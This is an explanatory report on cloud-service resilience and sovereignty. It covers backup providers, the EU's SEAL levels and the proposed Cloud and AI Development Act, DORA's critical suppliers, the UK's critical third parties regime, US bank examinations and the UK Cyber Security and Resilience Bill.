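Encryption can prevent an operator from reading a customer's data, because the customer can withhold the key. It can't prevent the operator from switching off the machines, which requires nothing from the customer. To guard against a shutdown, the customer needs other machines that the operator doesn't control.

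The customer copies its data to a second provider on a schedule and keeps versions of its programs that can run there. It manages its domain names and logins outside both providers and rehearses switching from one to the other. If the first provider suspends the account or loses a data centre, the customer starts the programs at the second and redirects its users.

Keeping a copy of the data with a second provider limits the damage if the first stops its service, and helps a customer recover data that someone has altered or deleted. It doesn't prevent the first provider from reading the data, and the second may be able to read it too unless the customer encrypts it first. Common failures include a copy that is months old and an automatic system that also copies deletions. One administrator may have the passwords for both accounts, and two American providers may have to obey the same sanctions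 order.

Moving large amounts of data takes time. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the 858 terabytes that South Korea's civil servants kept in G-Drive would take about eight days to copy. At that speed, the 8,000 terabytes that Unit 8200 reportedly moved out of Microsoft's Dutch data centres would take 74 days, so the unit must have had a much faster connection to finish within days.

Programs are often harder to move than data. A program written for Amazon's DynamoDB won't run on Google's databases until someone rewrites part of it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the hardest AI job to move, because it ties thousands of chips closely together and needs a site with enough power and cooling. Answering users' questions is easier to move, though the machines should be fairly near the users. Analysis that can wait until night is the easiest to move.

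Storage for a second copy can be cheap. At a hypothetical €20 per terabyte a month, a copy of G-Drive would have cost about €17,000 a month. Keeping spare servers and staff who know both systems costs far more. Providers have also charged customers for taking data out, although Abeltino writes that Google charges no exit fees. The EU's Data Act is due to ban switching charges from January 2027.

| Safeguard | Reading | Altering | Stopping | Using the machines | How it often fails |
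|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rights | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Somebody grants too much |
| Temporary access | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | A false request looks routine |
| Several approvers | Limits | Limits | Limits commands, not power cuts | Limits | All of them obey one superior |
| Protected logs | Reveal it later | Reveal it later | Reveal who gave the command | Reveal it later | Entries are missing or nobody reads them |
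| Customer-held keys | Prevent it for stored data | Reveal changes, but don't prevent deletion | No effect | No effect | The provider decrypts data to process it |
| Confidential computing | Prevents most of it during use | Reveals a changed program | No effect | No effect | Someone attacks the hardware |
| Copy with another provider | No effect, or adds a reader | Allows recovery | Allows recovery | No effect | The copy is old, or shares a login or government |

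### Amazon's sovereign cloud and S3NS

Some customers want protection from the provider's staff and also from its home government. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep data, operation or legal control within one country or bloc. These arrangements differ greatly, even between services that use American software.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is physically separate from Amazon's other regions and has its own login and billing systems, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). S3NS, a French joint venture between Google and the defence and electronics company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in its own data centres under the name PREMI3NS.

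| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS's PREMI3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the firm | Amazon, through a German parent company | Thales, in partnership with Google |
| Who employs the staff | Amazon's German subsidiaries, which hire EU residents | S3NS, with nearly 200 people in France |
| Who holds the keys | Customers can manage keys with Amazon's services and hardware | Customers can control keys, with hardware from Thales |
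| Who supplies updates | Amazon | Google, but S3NS tests them before installing them |

AWS has given its German companies European managers and a five-member advisory board that must act in the sovereign cloud's best interest. Three of the five members work for Amazon, so they can form a majority without the other two. Amazon still owns the companies, and owners can usually replace managers, so a US court might decide that Amazon controls the data in Brandenburg. The managers would have to obey European law, and it is unclear how that conflict would be resolved.

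Amazon says the service could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised staff in the EU can use a copy of the source code to maintain the service. This is a serious precaution against a shutdown ordered by the US government. But during a shutdown the staff would have to fix flaws that colleagues elsewhere normally fix, and they would eventually need new chips.

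Google has much less opportunity to read data in S3NS because it doesn't run the machines. In December 2025 the service received France's SecNumCloud qualification, which requires annual audits and protection against foreign laws, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Thales makes a stronger claim in *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, where it says the service has "immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws".

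The claim is more convincing for data than for updates. S3NS sends each Google update to a "quarantine" system that holds no customer data. S3NS has access to Google's source code, and its programs take the update apart and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install it. But about five million components change every year, so people can't examine most of them closely, and a well-hidden flaw could get through. The US government could also order Google to stop sending updates. The service would then keep running but become less secure as people discovered new flaws.

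### The European Commission's levels

The European Commission has tried to measure such differences with its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, which has five levels, from SEAL-0, for services entirely under foreign control, to SEAL-4, for complete EU control with no critical foreign suppliers. At SEAL-2, customers control their encryption and EU law applies, but the service may lose its updates if a foreign supplier withdraws. At SEAL-3, foreign suppliers have only marginal control. The Commission assesses a provider in eight areas, such as law, data and supply chain, and the provider's overall level is its lowest in any area.

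The Commission used the levels in a €180 million purchase of cloud services for EU institutions and set SEAL-2 as the minimum. In April 2026 it chose four bidders. Scaleway, STACKIT and a group including OVHcloud reached SEAL-3. A group led by the Belgian company Proximus, which uses S3NS, reached SEAL-2, according to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026).

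That announcement describes SEAL-3 services as immune from disruption by suppliers outside the EU. This claim is too strong, since the Commission's own guidance acknowledges that nobody can realistically reach SEAL-4 while Europe depends on foreign chips. It also acknowledges that much of the evidence came from the bidders and took a lot of work to check.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, with a separate set of four levels for clouds that serve the public sector. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the main requirements:

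| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled firm must guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | All operating staff and equipment in the EU, an EU security certificate, and protection against foreign access, sanctions and interruptions |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, or control from a country that the Commission has approved |
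| 4 | EU control without exceptions, including effective control of all the software |

Nearly all public-sector providers would need level 1. Governments would assess the risks of more sensitive work, such as in health, energy and policing, and could require a higher level for it. The proposal was still in the EU's legislative process on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

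Amazon's sovereign cloud could probably reach level 2 but not level 3, unless the Commission approved the United States. One condition for approval is that the country can't force cloud providers to disrupt their services. This condition would be hard to reconcile with the American sanctions that barred US companies from serving the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. S3NS might reach level 3 because its owner is French, but it seems unable to reach level 4 while Google designs the software.

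### Objections from both sides

European cloud companies think the proposed law is too lenient. CISPE, their trade association, argues in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) that levels 1 and 2 shouldn't be called sovereign, because almost any vendor could meet them. It also says a loophole would let a European reseller qualify for a high level while a foreign-controlled subcontractor supplied part of the service, as long as the subcontractor had no direct access to sensitive data. Public bodies also wouldn't have to check whether a European service existed.

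*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. It also objects that the law would assess software but not hardware, and recommends that public bodies use several providers by default.

American companies think the proposal is too strict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, called it discriminatory and warned that it could fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Abeltino argues that the EU should judge providers by their technical controls, such as keys held outside Google, instead of by geography.

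Abeltino's argument is strong on the risk that a provider reads its customers' data. A hospital whose files only it can decrypt is better protected with an American provider than with a careless French one that keeps the keys. But holding the keys doesn't help if the US government orders the provider to stop its service, and that risk depends on who owns the firm and where its engineers work. The European critics are right that level 2 leaves much of this risk in place. Their own services face a smaller version of it because they also buy foreign chips.

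The SEAL levels had already caused a dispute. heise online's *Sharp criticism of the EU framework for cloud sovereignty* reported that CISPE feared European firms would score worse than American hyperscalers, and InfoQ (2025) reported concern that large firms had more staff to handle the paperwork. A Commission spokesperson replied that the tender created a level playing field, according to TechRadar's *EU efforts to reduce reliance on US hyperscalers under fire*. The April results went against CISPE's fear, since the three highest-rated bidders all used their own European technology, but they came from a single purchase in which sovereignty was a main aim.

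Cost may decide more purchases than either argument. Amazon plans to spend more than €7.8 billion on its sovereign cloud in Germany by 2040, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. The sovereign cloud opened with just over 90 services, fewer than half the number in Amazon's ordinary cloud. European providers must spread such costs over only about 15% of their home market, while AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%. The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, which is nearly 1,500 times the value of the Commission's own sovereign cloud contract.

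## Rules for critical data centres and banks' cloud suppliers

The EU's proposed sovereignty levels would apply to public bodies, but banks buy from the same cloud providers. Financial supervisors have traditionally checked banks one at a time, for example by reading each bank's contract with Amazon and asking how that bank would cope if Amazon failed.

Suppose 30 banks run their payments on Amazon's cloud, and each plans to rent 2,000 servers from Google if Amazon fails. Google has 20,000 servers free. Each plan would use a tenth of them, so a supervisor could reasonably approve all 30. If Amazon then failed, the banks would need 60,000 servers at once, and 20 of the banks would get none.

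Some of a bank's dependence on cloud companies is hard for even the bank to see. A bank that avoids Amazon may still buy fraud-detection software from a firm that runs it on Amazon's machines. A supervisor that licenses banks has traditionally had little or no authority over their suppliers. It can tell a bank to improve its contract with Amazon but can't order Amazon to change how it tests software.

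### How the EU names critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, tries to fill this gap. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine these registers to see which suppliers many firms share. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes this as the first step in choosing the critical suppliers.

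The choice rests on four criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The authorities consider how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, whether they use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies:

- **Cloud and software:** AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP
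- **Data centres:** Equinix and InterXion, which belongs to Digital Realty
- **Telecoms:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data and software:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk

Each company has one of the three authorities as its Lead Overseer, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. Outside the EU, it can inspect only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities don't object. This could matter for a supplier like AWS, which has some of its central systems in Virginia.

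After an inspection, the overseer can recommend changes, such as fixing a security weakness or not subcontracting certain work outside the EU. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer can make the refusal public. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

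The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €100 billion a year would pay up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months, which is 0.5% of its annual turnover. No such fine is publicly known so far.

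### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's equivalent regime came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to no companies for its first 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not yet naming any. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* also cites Amazon's October 2025 outage as a sign of how much British finance depended on a few suppliers.

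On 10 July 2026 the Treasury announced the first four "critical third parties": AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority began overseeing them three days later, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).

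The regulators' rules require these companies to map the people, systems and subcontractors behind their important services to financial firms, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and affected customers. Unlike the EU's overseers, the British regulators can give a supplier binding directions. They can't fine it, but they can criticise it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

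All four companies are also on the EU's list, but Britain has not yet named any data centre landlords or telecoms companies. CyrusOne, whose cooling failure halted trading at CME, is on neither list.

### Bank examiners at Amazon

In the United States, federal banking agencies have had the power since 1962, under the Bank Service Company Act, to examine certain work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The agency that supervises Capital One can therefore examine Amazon's work for the bank.

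In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia. Amazon staff escorted them and let them read some documents on the company's laptops, but not take any away. Regulators have been firmer with a smaller supplier, the banking technology firm Jack Henry. After Hurricane Sandy flooded one of its sites in 2012, they made the company sign a formal agreement to improve its disaster recovery.

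US rules also require a supplier to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts their services for four hours or more. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. The agencies do not publish a list of critical cloud suppliers like the EU's or Britain's, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies they examine or what they find.

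### Britain's data centres as critical infrastructure

These financial regimes cover suppliers because banks use them. A data centre that serves hospitals and shops rather than banks needs a different regulator, and Britain has been slow to appoint one.

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. A minister told Parliament that the designation recognised that losing data centres could badly affect essential services, defence or the functioning of the state, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th November 2025*. The designation makes operators eligible for more government help, as Current News' *Government designates data centres as critical national infrastructure* reported, but it doesn't require them to do anything. The UK government's *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, acknowledged that the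 industry still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce rules for data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, roughly the power used by eight racks of 72 GB200 chips. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner. The rules would apply to most government sites, but not to those that the intelligence agencies run or that handle secret or top-secret government data.

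The communications regulator, Ofcom, would oversee the operators. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, including power and cooling failures, and report serious incidents and near misses. They would have to send a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would also have to tell customers whom an incident had probably harmed. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and order urgent security measures.

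To show why the law is needed, the government cites a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas', a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, failed and took down most clinical systems at three hospitals. The new data centre duties would probably not have applied to these sites, because the trust ran them itself and a hospital's server rooms are unlikely to reach 10 megawatts. The trust already had security duties under Britain's 2018 rules for essential services, which cover health.

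The bill was close to passing by December 2026. On 24 November, MPs rejected at least one of the House of Lords' amendments by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, the duties on data centres would still need further regulations before they start. Ministers plan to write these after consulting the industry, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

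### Directions from ministers

The bill would also let a minister order a regulated company to act against a threat to national security. The minister could, for example, tell the company to isolate a high-risk system or improve its monitoring, according to ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. The UK government says it has no such power over these companies now, even if a hostile state is preparing a disruptive attack inside their systems.

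A power to isolate a system can also be used to stop a service, so it matters who checks the minister who holds it. In February 2026 a minister told MPs that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions. Nine days later the minister wrote to them about the government's "default position" on showing Parliament copies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A default allows exceptions, even though secret directions are the ones that most need outside review.

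Some parliamentarians want ministers to have more power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency that an AI system had caused or worsened (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). In September, Kelly reported that members of the Lords had also called for an AI "kill switch" (*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). In August, the government floated a power to ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, 2026).

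### The EU's wider rules

The EU already has a general law, the NIS2 directive, that covers medium-sized and large cloud providers and data centre operators, whoever their customers are. These companies must control access to their systems, manage risks from suppliers and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under the detailed rules, a complete outage of a cloud service counts as significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes.

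NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which were due by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that had not reported fully adopting it. They included Luxembourg and Ireland, where AWS and Microsoft have the subsidiaries on the EU's list of critical suppliers. Some countries, such as Germany, have since passed their laws. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive.

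The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty levels for public-sector clouds, is not yet law. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). This goal helps explain why the operators' trade association, EUDCA (2026), welcomed the proposal.

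### How the regimes compare

| | DORA | UK critical third parties | US Bank Service Company Act | NIS2 | UK bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 19 named suppliers to finance | Four named suppliers to finance | Companies doing certain work for banks | Medium and large cloud and data centre firms, among others | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner |
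| Access controls | Overseer can examine them and recommend changes | Binding rules on security | Examiners can treat the work as the bank's own | Required by law | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures, with details to follow |
| Incident reports | Banks report to supervisors | Supplier reports to regulators and affected firms | Supplier tells banks, which tell regulators | Within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | Within 24 and 72 hours |
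| Inspection | Yes, but needs consent outside the EU | Investigations and expert reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Ofcom |
| Penalties | Daily fines for obstruction only | Public criticism and restrictions, but no fines | Enforcement action | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important firms | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| Power to direct the operator | No, only recommendations | Yes | Agencies can issue orders | Yes, to correct failings | Yes, including by ministers for national security |

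The bill's top penalty is the higher of the two amounts, and continuing breaches could cost up to £100,000 a day, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and what it means*. A law Singapore passed in October lets its regulator fine data centre operators up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, according to Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence.

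### A software fault

An inspector would probably not have found the timing error behind Amazon's October 2025 outage, since Amazon's own engineers had missed it. But an inspector might have found that Amazon had no established procedure for recovering its server-management system, or that services in other regions depended on Virginia. Britain's mapping rule should expose dependencies like the one on Virginia, though the first maps are not due until 2027.

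The bill's data centre rules are better suited to failures of physical equipment than of software. Ofcom could ask an operator whether its staff know how to drain a cooling tower before a frost, but it would have less scope to ask about a database. None of the regimes requires banks to spread their services across more providers.

### Insider misuse

Inspectors can do more about careless access. They can pick 20 accounts and compare the rights managers approved with those staff received, much as the US Treasury's inspector general did. They can also check how quickly a company closes the accounts of people it fires.

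The British bill would extend such checks to medium-sized and large managed service providers, which look after other organisations' computers. A British company in the same business as the Akhter brothers' employer might therefore be regulated.

Theft by someone with legitimate access is harder to deal with, because the deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company notices it, and a careful insider may leave nothing unusual to notice. NIS2 helps slightly, because an operator must report compromised physical access to the building even if no service stopped.

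### A foreign government's order

Suppose the US government puts a German bank under sanctions and Microsoft has to stop serving it. DORA requires critical suppliers from outside the EU to have a subsidiary inside it, so European supervisors could question Microsoft's subsidiary. But they could not overrule the order to the parent company, and Microsoft would be unlikely to follow a recommendation to keep serving the bank if doing so risked American penalties.

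If the American government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a British bank, British regulators could direct the company to continue, but it would then face the same kind of legal conflict as over the French hospital's records. American bank examiners would not help, because they work for the government that gave the order.

The higher levels of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act address this risk directly, but they cover purchases by the public sector, not by commercial banks. British MPs rejected a milder step in June 2026, voting 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A bank worried about an order from a foreign government still has to arrange its own copy with a provider that the foreign government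 can't compel.

### Cost and duplication

The British government estimates that its bill will cost less than £150 million a year across all the sectors it covers. Regulators will be able to recover their full costs from the companies they oversee, which may pass those costs on to customers.

The industry's stronger complaint is about duplicate reporting. If a fault stopped AWS's services in London, the company might have to report to the financial regulators as a critical third party and to the Information Commission as a cloud provider. If the fault began with the building's power, Ofcom might want a report as well. Customers in Frankfurt could add reports under EU law. Much of the information would be the same, and engineers would have to supply it while still trying to restore the service.

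Governments have started to address the overlap between regulators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place to file several kinds of incident report, and in January 2026 British and EU financial supervisors agreed to cooperate on the suppliers they both oversee. Separate inspections are easier to justify than separate forms, because Ofcom would check generators while the Bank of England would check whether payments could continue.

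### Whether recommendations are enough

Critics of DORA object that a supplier can reject its overseer's advice without paying a fine. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier, but that threat is hard to believe. Ordering banks to leave AWS within a month, for example, could cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

Recommendations have some force because cloud providers want banks' business, and a published refusal to follow one would give each bank's supervisor a reason to question the bank about its provider. But this pressure works best on suppliers that customers can easily replace, and the authorities chose these 19 partly because they are hard to replace.

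Critics in Britain worry more about who the bill leaves out. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee said in November that the bill offered a useful baseline but that "its scope is limited". The article notes that the bill excludes most of the public sector. The bill's enforcement is stronger than DORA's, though, because Ofcom could fine a data centre operator for leaving a known weakness unrepaired, which is a much easier threat to carry out than telling the operator's customers to leave.
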